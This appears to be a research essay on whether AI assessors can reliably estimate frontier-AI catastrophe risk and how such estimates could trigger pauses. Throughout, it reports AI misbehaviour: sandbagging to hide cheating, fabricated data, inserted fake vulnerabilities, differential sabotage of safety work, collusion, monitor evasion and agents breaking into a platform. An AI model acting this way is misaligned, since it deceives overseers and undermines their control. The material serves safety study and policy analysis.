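He calls one of them "evaluation failures", where people can't get good work out of an AI because they can't tell whether the work is good. Programmers can run a piece of code to see if it works, but nobody can look at a 2% estimate of catastrophe and see that it should have been 0.2% or 10%. If laboratory staff grade the estimates during training, the assessor may learn to give estimates the staff find reasonable, which are probably close to the ones they would have made anyway.

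"Differential sabotage" means that an AI seeking power would do worse on safety work than on other work, because it would not want the safety work to succeed. Such an assessor could forecast elections and oil prices very well and still understate the one risk that might lead to a pause. People could not detect this from its scores in forecasting tournaments, since it would have no reason to mislead anyone about elections or oil prices.

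The "dangerous rogue options" objection is that an AI capable enough to help would also be capable of overpowering humanity, so people would need good reason to trust it before using it. This seems less serious for risk assessment than for most safety research. An assessor can work without internet access, read files without changing them and output only a few numbers, while an AI doing safety research has to write and run code. But the assessor would still learn a lot about the laboratory's security weaknesses, and its numbers would influence what the laboratory did next.

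Carlsmith adds in a footnote that delegation can do harm even when the AI behaves as intended, because people come to rely on it and understand less themselves. If a laboratory's staff stopped making their own risk estimates, they would find it hard to notice errors in the AI's estimates.

### Honest error and the limits of a track record

Capable models still make basic mistakes. thezvi discusses examples from Mythos Preview, the model that reviewed Anthropic's draft system cards. It repeatedly presented plausible guesses as verified facts, and in one case it wrote an elaborate report after a tool returned nothing. People can catch an invented result by running the tool again, but it is much harder to catch an estimate that is based on real evidence and wrong by a factor of ten.

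The obvious check is the assessor's track record, but catastrophes are too rare for this to work well. If an event has probability p in each of n independent cases, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because −ln 0.05 is about 3, and −ln(1 − p) is about p when p is small. Thirty releases without a catastrophe therefore rule out only risks above about 10% per release. Ruling out a 1% risk takes about 300 cases, which a laboratory that released a frontier model every month would need 25 years to collect.

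Even a short record can show that an assessor is far too optimistic, but it can't show whether a risk is 1% or 0.1%. If an assessor puts the risk at 1% for each of 30 releases and nothing happens, that outcome is about 17 times as likely if the true risk is 1% than if it is 10%. But it is only 1.3 times as likely if the true risk is 0.1% than if it is 1%.

The calculation also assumes that every case carries the same risk. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi argues that the true risk keeps rising until a disaster happens, and that the lack of one so far is only modest evidence of safety. For example, if the risk is 0.1% for the first release and doubles with each new one, the first six releases have a 94% chance of passing without a disaster, but the seventh carries a risk of 6.4%.

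### Validation on smaller events

As a partial remedy, Abaluck proposes testing the assessor on related events that happen more often. Examples include the release dates of flagship models, the benchmark scores of unreleased ones, changes in a company's valuation after a release, and security incidents short of disaster. He would first test whether an assessor with inside information forecasts these better than the public can.

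Abaluck would then test the assessor on possible steps towards catastrophe, such as the ability of AI systems to improve other AI systems. When Mythos Preview received code that trains a small neural network, it made the training about 52 times as fast, compared with 4 times for a skilled human. Abaluck suggests repeating this exercise with more sophisticated models to see whether the assessor can predict the speedup. He would compare its forecasts with those of superforecasters or prediction markets.

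These tests give useful results fairly quickly. Suppose an assessor gives each of 100 independent security incidents a 20% chance of happening. If those probabilities are right, about 20 will happen, and the number will nearly always fall between 12 and 28. If 35 happen, the assessor is too optimistic.

Forecasting release dates is a weak test of judgement, because an assessor that can read the staff's plans will beat outsiders even if its judgement is poor. Forecasting minor security incidents is a better test because they share some causes with major ones, such as weak monitoring or excessive permissions. But a catastrophe would probably need several safeguards to fail together, and an assessor whose 20% forecasts are well calibrated may still be badly wrong when it forecasts 0.1%.

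If an AI assessor gives a 5% chance of disaster on release and the laboratory pauses, nobody finds out whether 5% was right. The forecasts that people can score therefore come mostly from cases where the assessor was reassuring or the laboratory ignored it. Good forecasts of minor incidents are weak evidence of honesty, because a dishonest assessor could forecast these accurately and distort only the estimate that mattered. Abaluck's tests are worth running because they would screen out incompetent assessors, but they can't rule out sabotage.

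### Favouritism and shared mistakes

Claude models score many of the audits of other Claude models, so Anthropic tests whether they favour Claude models. For the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic asked several models to grade synthetic transcripts of an AI agent. In some, the agent did something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. The instructions attributed each transcript either to Claude or to another frontier model, and Anthropic measured whether the graders were more lenient when the transcript was attributed to Claude.

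Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient towards transcripts presented as Claude's, especially when its instructions identified it as Claude. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 favoured them by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. An earlier version of Mythos Preview favoured them by less than 0.1 points, which was not significantly different from zero.

These results are encouraging, but a small Claude model wrote all the transcripts, including those labelled as another model's. thezvi argues that this method no longer works because Claude can recognise another Claude's writing. If it can, even a strongly biased grader might ignore the false label and give both versions the same score, which would make it look impartial. He would instead have Claude and a different judge score real transcripts from Claude and other models, then compare how much higher each judge scores the Claude transcripts.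 If Claude scored them one point higher on average and the other judge only 0.2 points higher, the 0.8-point difference would need explaining. The other judge should come from a developer with no model in the comparison, so that its own favouritism couldn't explain the difference.

A bigger problem is that an assessor may make the same mistakes as the system it assesses, even if it doesn't favour that system. An outside critique of the Opus 4.8 system card makes this objection. Opus 4.7 summarised Opus 4.8's training transcripts and graded how well Opus 4.8 followed Anthropic's written principles. The two investigators in the automated audit were Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the usual refusals. Anthropic acknowledged that judgements by Opus 4.7 might inherit that model's biases, but used the self-preference test as evidence that the effect was small.

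According to the critique, however, the test controls only for the label. If similar training has led both models to treat a certain shortcut as harmless, Opus 4.7 will overlook it no matter who the transcript is attributed to. A laboratory may never notice a mistake that all its graders share, though it can measure favouritism and correct for it. The UK's AI Security Institute and the testing company Andon Labs also examined Opus 4.8, which helps, but they covered fewer scenarios.

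### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that somebody is testing it, can undermine an assessment in two ways. The model under assessment may behave better in tests than in real use, which gives even an honest assessor misleading evidence. The assessor may also be more careful or honest when it thinks people are checking its answers.

Recent models are fairly good at recognising tests. When the AI Security Institute asked Opus 4.8 to tell evaluations from real use, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. Measuring how often a model considers unprompted whether it is being tested is harder. According to thezvi, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 mentioned being tested more often than other recent models did, while data from Petri suggested the opposite. Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong.

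According to Mythos Preview's review, Opus 4.7 became more deceptive when Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with being tested, though Anthropic called the overall effect modest. thezvi lists examples in which the model fabricated data, claimed to be human or inserted a fake vulnerability into a codebase. Such cases were rare, and Anthropic reported low rates of deception overall in its evaluations of Opus 4.7.

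thezvi concludes that a desire not to get caught meaningfully restrains Opus 4.7. That may be right, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than it first appears, because suppressing internal activity can disturb a model in other ways. In a later experiment on Opus 4.8, Anthropic also suppressed some meaningless patterns as a control, and one of them reduced the model's remarks about being tested roughly as much as the real patterns did. The results still give a laboratory reason to suspect that tests make a model look somewhat more honest than it is.

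### Deliberate distortion

An AI assessor could distort its risk estimate without telling an obvious lie. It could give too much weight to reassuring evidence, fail to follow up a worrying result, or report a 0.5% risk when its own best estimate was 3%. Readers can't easily tell this from honest disagreement, because competent forecasters often differ by that much.

Anthropic has looked for a related behaviour called sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded 1,000 transcripts from such tests of Mythos Preview, and a researcher read the 20 it flagged. One contained possible sandbagging. Mythos Preview had improperly obtained the correct answers to a prediction task, then deliberately submitted less accurate ones so that its score would look less suspicious. Anthropic does not consider this a central example of sandbagging,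 because the model was apparently trying to hide cheating rather than ability. The case is still worrying for using such a model as an assessor, because the model chose its answers partly for how they would look to a reviewer.

The researcher read only flagged transcripts, so this check doesn't show how many cases Sonnet 4.6 missed. Even if the researcher read 60 of the other 980 at random and found no missed cases, up to 5% of the 980, or 49, could still be missed cases.

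Current models don't seem very good at concealment. Anthropic tests whether a model can complete a harmful side task without alerting an AI monitor. Under realistic conditions, Mythos Preview succeeded about 4–5% of the time, compared with 0–3% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic is moderately confident that Mythos Preview couldn't have kept a dangerous goal secret throughout its alignment assessment. But a model could deliberately skew a probability without taking any action that a monitor can see, whereas the side task requires such actions.

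Reading the assessor's written reasoning would catch only some distortion. Opus 4.8 speculated in writing about graders in about 0.1% of training episodes, but its internal activity showed signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, and signs that it was exploiting that awareness in about 0.5%. The last figure is rough and includes some harmless cases, but it suggests that a model can consider how to please a grader without writing it down.

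Developers can at least acknowledge explicitly that an assessment may be distorted. In a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) examined whether deception could significantly distort its assessment of each of three key claims about the model. An AI assessor's report should include the same analysis of the assessor.

### Scientist AI

A more ambitious approach is to build an assessor with no motive to mislead. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. It has two parts. A world model generates theories about causes and effects that could explain the data, and works out how probable each theory is. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories:

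P(answer) = Σ P(theory given the data) × P(answer given the theory)

For example, a laboratory might ask an AI assessor how likely a new model is to cause a serious incident. The assessor might put a 90% probability on the model being as well behaved as it looks, in which case the chance of an incident is 0.1%. It would then put the other 10% on the model behaving well only when its inputs suggest that people are watching, in which case the chance is 20%. The combined estimate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%. If the assessor considered only the more likely possibility, its estimate would be 0.1%.

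Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that a Scientist AI would be honest because of how it is designed and trained. They say dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to act, and goals. A Scientist AI would have the intelligence, but it would output only probabilities and keep no lasting memory with which to pursue a plan. Its training objective would also have a single best solution, the correct probability according to the world model, so an AI that reached this solution could not choose an answer for its effect on people.

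According to the paper, a classifier trained simply to predict has no preference between outcomes, but one trained with double weight on a certain class of cases does. A laboratory that disliked false alarms could introduce such a preference into an assessor by giving double weight to cases in which nothing went wrong. Under the usual logarithmic scoring rule, the assessor would then score best by reporting a risk of about 5.3% when the true risk is 10%.

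An ordinary language model learns to predict what people write, including their lies and mistakes. Under the proposal, a Scientist AI would instead treat "this model is safe" as something a person or an AI said, and would estimate separately whether it was true. That would be valuable in an assessor, because much of its evidence would be statements by the laboratory's staff and by the model under assessment.

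Because a prediction can change the outcome, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues also suggest asking what would happen in an imagined world where the Scientist AI doesn't exist or has no influence. This is the right question for a decision about pausing. If a warning would lead to a pause, an assessor that accounted for its own influence could correctly report a low risk, and the laboratory might then see no reason to pause.

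As of February 2025, the Scientist AI was still a research plan. The short-term aim was to adapt an existing frontier model into a guardrail that would estimate the harm a user's request could cause, and the longer-term aim was to train a new system from scratch. The adapted version would offer much weaker assurance because it would be built on a model trained to imitate people and earn rewards.

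Even the full version would have problems, several of which the paper acknowledges. A real neural network only approximates the best solution, so the argument that it has no freedom to mislead no longer strictly holds. According to the paper, more computing power should improve the approximation, but that would not help if the world model had left out the theory that mattered, because the probabilities are correct only according to the world model.

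People could also turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal, then carrying out the answers. The paper proposes using the Scientist AI itself to block dangerous queries, but such a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards. An assessor would probably need to be about as capable as the AI it assesses, but the laboratories now put most of their effort into agents. The design addresses the motive to distort assessments better than anything else proposed so far, but an assessor without goals can still make mistakes, and a company would have to build it in time.

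### Checks that work on existing models

A laboratory can depend less on one model family by using assessors from several developers. Abaluck recommends this partly to prevent collusion, in which the system under assessment offers an assessor something in return for a misleading forecast. He would keep the choice of assessors secret from the laboratory and trigger an alert if anyone detected communication between the system and an assessor. Laboratories would worry about letting a rival's model read their code, so he would run the assessors in a sealed environment. It would release only the forecasts, and the explanations would go to the regulator.

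If any one of five AI assessors can raise the alarm, and each has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, a safe model will trigger at least one alarm 41% of the time. Taking the median of their answers avoids most of these false alarms and stops a single dishonest assessor from moving the result much, but it also discards the warning when only one assessor detects a real danger. A sensible compromise is to use the median and have people investigate large disagreements.

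Using models from several developers probably helps less than it seems to, because the models are trained on much of the same text and would all depend on the same files. Abaluck doubts that anyone can entirely prevent an AI system from hiding code from the assessors, and wants the assessors to allow for that risk in their forecasts.

Testers can check whether an assessor's estimates are logically consistent without knowing any outcomes. If it gives a 3% chance of a serious incident within three months and a 2% chance of one within a year, at least one estimate must be wrong by half a percentage point or more, because the year includes those three months. Testers can also put related questions to separate copies of the assessor. If the copies give a 5% chance of an attempted break-in, a 20% chance that an attempt succeeds and a 0.2% chance of a successful break-in, the estimates are inconsistent,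 because the first two imply 1%. Another test is to change the developer's name in the files and see whether the estimate changes.

These checks make crude distortion harder, since a dishonest assessor would have to keep many answers consistent. But an assessor that mistakenly rates the laboratory's containment as perfect can still answer every question consistently.

The most useful remedy may be to require evidence that people can check. An assessor that reports weak containment should demonstrate a way through it, and one that reports suspected sabotage should point to the code. If an outside expert can reproduce the finding, the assessor's honesty matters much less. This requirement protects well against needless pauses but not against false reassurance, because an assessor biased toward scaling could hide a risk by reporting that it had found nothing.

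Comparing the findings of two assessors can help estimate how many flaws both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. If one assessor finds 12 real flaws, another finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Together they have found 14, so about one remains. The method assumes that the assessors search independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. If both miss the same well-hidden flaws, the estimate will be too low.

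## Turning an estimated risk into a decision to pause

Even if everyone trusts an assessor's risk estimate, somebody still has to decide how much risk justifies pausing a training run, who can order the pause and what would end it. Jason Abaluck, who proposed testing assessors on smaller events, has also designed a system of regulation based on their forecasts.

### Abaluck's conditional regulation

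In Abaluck's plan, a government agency or its contractor builds several AI assessors from different frontier models. Every frontier laboratory must give them read-only access to its code, training runs and research notes. Each assessor then forecasts the chance of specific disasters within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, assuming the laboratory continues its current and planned research. A dashboard tracks these probabilities, and a rule fixed in advance combines them into a headline figure. Superforecasters also make forecasts, but less often, until tests show that the AI assessors are as good.

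If the headline figure crosses a threshold, the laboratory pauses frontier development and people carry out an extensive safety audit. The laboratory resumes development when the forecast risk of resuming has fallen for a fixed period.

The fixed period matters because estimates fluctuate. Suppose the true risk stays above the threshold, but random error gives each weekly estimate a 30% chance of falling below it. If one low estimate were enough to end the pause, it would last about three weeks on average. If the rule required four low estimates in a row, any given four weeks would have less than a 1% chance of ending it. Requiring several low estimates only helps with random error. If the estimates rest on a mistake about the laboratory's security, the same mistake will probably affect them every week.

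Abaluck expects that some laboratories will hide information to avoid a shutdown. He would punish wilful concealment with large civil penalties, then with the loss of permission to train or deploy frontier models, and finally with criminal charges. Without penalties, a laboratory could lower its forecast risk by keeping worrying results out of the research notes. Even with penalties, researchers can discuss a bad result in person and never write it down.

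He also wants each forecast to be as precise as a contract on a prediction market. It must fix five things, which he illustrates with his question about GPT-7:

- **The condition.** OpenAI gives software developers general access to GPT-7 before 1 June 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. Examples of these are training the model to refuse dangerous requests, checking the identity of customers who ask high-risk biology questions, and restricting some features to approved users.
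- **The outcome and its severity.** An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people.
- **The deadline.** The deaths occur by 1 June 2029.
- **The place and population.** Human deaths anywhere in the world count.
- **The model's causal role.** The incident would not have happened without access to GPT-7, or that access contributed substantially to it.

The condition is the weakest part of this example. If OpenAI added only identity checks, forecasters could disagree about whether it had released GPT-7 "without enhanced safeguards". The deadline is also rather early, since a release that helped someone start a two-year weapons project would count as safe.

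### When a pause is worth its cost

If 50 of 1,000 planned training runs are dangerous, an assessor that flags 80% of the dangerous runs and 10% of the safe ones will raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones. A flagged run therefore has about a 30% chance of being dangerous (40/135), and an unflagged run has about a 1.2% chance (10/865).

Now suppose a dangerous run causes a loss of 100 if it goes ahead, while a pause costs 2 and halves the risk. If the probability of danger is q, continuing has an expected loss of 100q and pausing has one of 2 + 50q. Pausing is better when q is above 4%. In general, it is better when

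q > c / (L × r)

where c is the cost of the pause, L is the loss from a disaster and r is the share of the risk that the pause removes.

A laboratory that pauses whenever the assessor raises the alarm pauses 13.5% of its runs, which adds an average loss of 0.27 per run. The dangerous runs it pauses still contribute an expected loss of 2.0, and the ones the assessor misses contribute 1.0, for a total of 3.27. The table compares this total with the results of ignoring the assessor and of following an assessor that has come to raise the alarm less readily.

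| Policy | Expected loss with the original assessor | Expected loss with the reluctant assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Always pause | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Pause only after an alarm | 3.27 | 4.56 |

Without an assessor, this laboratory should pause every run, because the initial 5% risk is above the 4% threshold. The assessor is useful mainly for identifying the many runs that can safely continue. If only 3% of runs were dangerous, the laboratory would continue by default, and the assessor would be useful for identifying the runs to pause.

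The last column shows what happens if commercial pressure leads the operators to require stronger evidence for an alarm, so that the assessor detects 20% of dangerous runs and raises false alarms for 2% of safe ones. When the assessor raises no alarm, the chance of danger is now 4.1%. This is still above the threshold for pausing, so the laboratory should pause whatever the assessor reports. If it keeps treating the lack of an alarm as permission to continue, it does slightly worse than if it always paused.

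The staff might not notice this decline. They would see far fewer alarms, and a slightly higher proportion would be correct (34% instead of 30%). Only a test on known dangerous cases, like the audits of deliberately flawed models, would reveal it.

### How much a pause achieves

The result in this example depends heavily on the assumption that a pause halves the risk. If a pause removed only 5% of the risk, the threshold would be 40%, and even an alarm would not justify pausing.

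Economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes two sources of danger. "State hazard" comes from running a model of a given ability and accumulates every month. "Step hazard" comes from training a stronger model and depends on how far ability advances rather than how fast. A pause suspends step hazard, but state hazard continues to accumulate. If the laboratory learns nothing during the pause, the next step will be just as dangerous, and the pause will have added months of state hazard. In Gan's model, a pause therefore reduces total risk only through the safety research the laboratory does with the extra time.

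Nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. Gan illustrates the difficulty with a scenario based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. A regulator promises to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to delay development by no more than a year. Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so the research must halve the danger about 5.8 times. If each halving takes 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety, the work takes about 17 months. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so with the permitted 12-month delay it can last at most 30. The regulator can't keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

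Gan also finds a policy that keeps both promises if productivity is somewhat above this minimum. The laboratory first spends all its computing power on safety, then carries out its original development plan. Because computing power has grown in the meantime, the plan takes up a smaller share of it and leaves more for safety research. Even at the lowest productivity for which this works, the policy reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' AI services. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so these percentages are useful for comparing policies but not as forecasts.

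A pause can also be worthwhile because it gives people time to check whether an alarm is false. About 70% of the alarms in the training-run example are false, so a quick and reliable audit would let most paused runs resume early.

### Setting the threshold

Abaluck leaves the threshold for later analysis, but he says a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would require immediate action. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives 1% existential risk a month as an example of a limit for each company. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the risk, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates.

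For a single company, these limits are almost the same, since 1% a month adds up to 11.4% over a year (1 − 0.99¹²). But three companies that each used their full allowance would together reach a risk of 40% in about 17 months. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its limit is enormously high. For comparison, it notes that the American aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It also thinks even 1% may be extremely difficult to achieve while AI is rapidly improving itself.

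The formula for q gives a much lower threshold for extinction. If the loss were 10,000 instead of 100, pausing would be worthwhile above 0.04%. But showing that a risk was that low would take about 7,500 releases without a disaster, so an assessor's record couldn't show that it was accurate enough to apply such a threshold. A regulator could reasonably set a higher threshold and also require precautions that don't depend on the estimate.

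Whether a laboratory crosses a risk threshold also depends on how its separate risks are combined. Abaluck suggests that the headline figure might be the largest of the separate probabilities. If an assessor gave a 3% chance each to a biological disaster, a cyberattack and a loss of control over AI, the headline would be 3%. If the three were independent, the chance of at least one would be 8.7%. The laboratory could therefore stay under a 4% threshold even though its total risk was more than twice the threshold.

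A risk threshold is attractive mainly because companies can meet it in ways other than slowing down. The AI Futures Project points out that a company could choose a less efficient but safer design, or withdraw a model it had caught misbehaving. However, a company trying to keep this month's risk low may neglect safety research that would reduce risk only years later.

### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal one

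Abaluck's forecasts give the chance of disaster if the laboratory carries on. They don't show how much of that risk a pause would remove.

One problem is that a decision to release a model is evidence about the model. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 new models have a serious flaw, and each flawed model has a 20% chance of causing an incident if released. The safety team finds and blocks 75 of the flawed models. The company releases the other 925 models, of which 25 are flawed, and can expect five incidents. The chance of an incident given a release is therefore about 0.5%. If the company released every model, it could expect 20 incidents, a rate of 2%. Statisticians write the first probability as P(incident | release) and the second as P(incident | do(release)).

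An assessor that had learned from past releases could correctly estimate the risk at 0.5%. But if the board took this as a reason to skip the safety team's review, the risk would rise to 2%. An assessor that has all the safety team's information avoids most of this error, because it learns little from the decision to release. This is a good argument for Abaluck's inside access.

The decision also depends on what would happen without the release. If the chance of a biological disaster is 3% with GPT-7 and 2% without it, because attackers would use another company's model, withholding GPT-7 lowers the risk by only one percentage point. The fifth part of Abaluck's specification doesn't fully solve this problem, because GPT-7 could contribute substantially to an attack that would have happened anyway.

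Abaluck acknowledges that forecasts of outcomes under different remedies would be more relevant to the decision. He prefers conditional forecasts because forecasts for each remedy depend heavily on its details, and he accepts that his forecasts show that action is needed but not which action is right. Yet his plan makes a pause the default response. An assessor could instead forecast the risk under a few options. If the estimates were 3% for an ordinary release, 0.6% for a release with stronger safeguards and 0.5% for a six-month pause, the safeguards would probably be the better choice.

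### Why nobody can score a warning that works

When a laboratory pauses because of a forecast about the risk of continuing, nobody can test that forecast. If every laboratory paused at a threshold of 4%, people could score only forecasts below 4%. An assessor could then give 50% to risks that were really 5% and have the same record as one that correctly gave 5%, and it couldn't learn from the mistake.

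The costs of a pause are also easier to see than its benefits. If a laboratory paused after each of ten alarms like those in the training-run example, it would pay for all ten pauses. About three of the runs would have been dangerous, but nobody could say which three or show that pausing had prevented a disaster.

An assessor can partly get around this by attaching to each warning a claim that people can test during the pause. For instance, it might give a 60% chance that an outside team will escape from the laboratory's sealed test environment within two weeks. If a warning concerns only a minor fault, a regulator could also let a few randomly chosen activities continue and see what happens. Nobody should do this with a possible catastrophe, so the most important forecasts would still be tested less than the others.

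### Pausing after a model shows a dangerous ability

The if-then commitments in companies' safety policies avoid most of these forecasting problems because the trigger is something a model has already done. But they assume that if evaluators can't get a model to do a task that stands in for a harmful activity, the model lacks the ability. According to *Declare and Justify* (2024), evaluators don't always state this assumption. The model may have failed only because they used the wrong instructions or tools. Abaluck adds that a tested ability may be a poor guide to danger, or may appear only after a model has become dangerous in a way nobody measured. A forecast could give an earlier warning, but the developer could dispute it much more easily.

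*Coordinated Pausing* extends this kind of trigger to several companies. When one developer's model fails a set of evaluations, that developer pauses some of its research. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work, and each resumes only after meeting safety thresholds. In one version, the pauses are voluntary and depend on public pressure. In others, the developers agree to the terms together, or a single auditor tests all their models.

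A company loses less by pausing if its competitors pause too, because it doesn't fall as far behind them. If falling behind accounted for half the loss of 2 in the training-run example, a joint pause would reduce each company's loss to 1 and lower the threshold for pausing from 4% to 2%. The same reasoning applies when the trigger is a forecast.

A threshold can also trigger a milder response than a pause. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* favours thresholds for the automation of AI research, with incentives for companies to shift their resources once they cross one.

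### Fixed waiting periods

A waiting period can be set without a risk estimate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wants the law to impose a waiting period on frontier models much more capable than earlier ones. According to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News, companies would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using such a model to improve the next generation, and a government agency could extend the wait.

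Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait that begins when training ends and gives researchers time to study the new model. They can still use the model for safety and security work during the wait if the company has confirmed that it is safe to use internally. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

The effect depends on how much the new model speeds up research. If it makes research s times as fast, a wait of w days delays the next model by

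w × (1 − 1/s)

days, provided the remaining research would take longer than the wait. Suppose the next model needs 120 days of research at the old speed, and the new model doubles that speed. Without a wait, the research takes 60 days. With a 14-day wait it takes 67, and with a 90-day wait it takes 105. If the new model makes research only 10% faster, even the 90-day wait costs about eight days. A waiting period is therefore cheap if AI barely accelerates research and more restrictive if it accelerates research a lot.

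A 14-day wait still leaves room for very fast progress. If each model helped to build the next, a company could in principle produce 26 generations in a year, compared with four under a 90-day wait. The AI Futures Project's version is much stricter: companies would have to wait nine months after a model's training ended before using it for AI research. The project makes the same argument about cost, and suggests that people who doubt AI will rapidly improve itself might therefore accept the rule.

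Amodei thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) argues that companies should pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China.

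Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find this out. This is a serious gap, because a fixed wait ends on schedule even if no one has learned anything reassuring. A risk estimate could help fill it by informing the agency's decision about whether to extend the wait.

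### Speed limits that respond to evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a more flexible rule that caps how far a company can scale a technology in each period. In their mathematical model, people learn about the technology's dangers both by scaling it up and by waiting, but they can't reverse the scaling. The company may know more than the regulator, and it captures a disproportionate share of the benefits or bears too little of the harm.

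The regulator works out how far it would scale the technology if it were in control and had only its own information. It sets the cap at that level and updates it as evidence arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no tax or other restriction guarantees society a better result, whatever extra information the company has. A reckless company will scale up to the cap, which is as far as the regulator would have scaled. If a company stops below the cap, its private information must be bad enough to deter even a company that cares too little about the harm, so society benefits from its caution.

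They also show that, among rules with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never want to replace later. This matters for a pause because a company may ignore a threat that it expects the regulator to abandon.

Under such a limit, a pause is a period in which the cap doesn't rise. An AI assessor inside the laboratory could help the regulator set the cap by narrowing the gap between what the regulator and the company know. But the proof takes the regulator's beliefs as given. If the assessor persuaded everyone that a dangerous technology was safe, the cap would be too high and the company would have no reason to stay below it. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

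In their model, pausing also reduces what people learn from scaling, a drawback that arguments for pausing can overlook. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because later scaling taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. They wrote this in June 2026, the month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

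### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a much narrower trigger that the company introduced after that incident. Automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step as it generates text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which look for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system raising a concern.

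In the most serious cases, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the activity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as a requirement to pause immediately, but OpenAI's wording is slightly softer: the teams "are expected to" do so. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after the system first flagged a concern.

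The rule covers reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol use tools. It also covers all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it monitors.

Under this rule, teams pause when they are uncertain, whereas an ordinary capability threshold often lets them continue. The rule will stop many harmless activities. If one serious alert in 50 is real and the teams clear 90% of the false ones in time, they will pause about six activities for every real problem. This may still be sensible because stopping one activity loses far less than stopping a company's frontier development. If the loss were a thousandth as large and the other numbers in the training-run example stayed the same, the threshold would fall from 4% to 0.004%.

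Such monitoring can catch only behaviour that has already begun, so OpenAI needed another way to decide whether to start its largest planned reinforcement learning run. In August, it kept that run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and test its safeguards. OpenAI announced that it needed more evidence of alignment before starting the run, but did not say what level of risk it would accept.

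## Whether decision-makers would believe an AI's risk estimate

John Wentworth asked who would evaluate the risk, who would read the result and why they would act on it. These questions would remain even if the AI's assessments were very accurate. Carlsmith replied that specifying this would be too much detail for his framework. Wentworth also pointed out that humanity's survival depends on every developer staying within its safety range. An estimate may therefore have to convince rival companies and foreign governments as well as the directors of one laboratory.

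### Why people abandon an algorithm, or prefer it

Psychologists have studied how people respond to forecasts from machines, mostly with simple statistical models and small stakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people could earn money by betting on a model or a human forecaster. In the first, 361 people used application files to predict how well business students had done. Some saw the results of 15 of their own forecasts, some saw the model's results, some saw both and some neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more students.

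People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even though it forecast better than people did in all five experiments. In two of them, which asked where US states ranked by number of airline passengers, people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better, yet this group was still among the least likely to choose it. Seeing a human's mistakes had no comparable effect on the choice. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. However, among people who had seen the model do better, one of the four relevant experiments found no statistically clear drop in choosing it (p = 0.11).

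Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and then made a second estimate. The researchers measured

weight on advice = (second estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

which is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. Everyone received the same number, but some people were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. When participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, they gave the advice a weight of 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one. The algorithm label also won for predictions of song rankings (0.37 against 0.21) and romantic attraction (0.38 against 0.26). When 119 researchers predicted the result of the romantic attraction experiment, they expected on average that people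 would prefer human advice.

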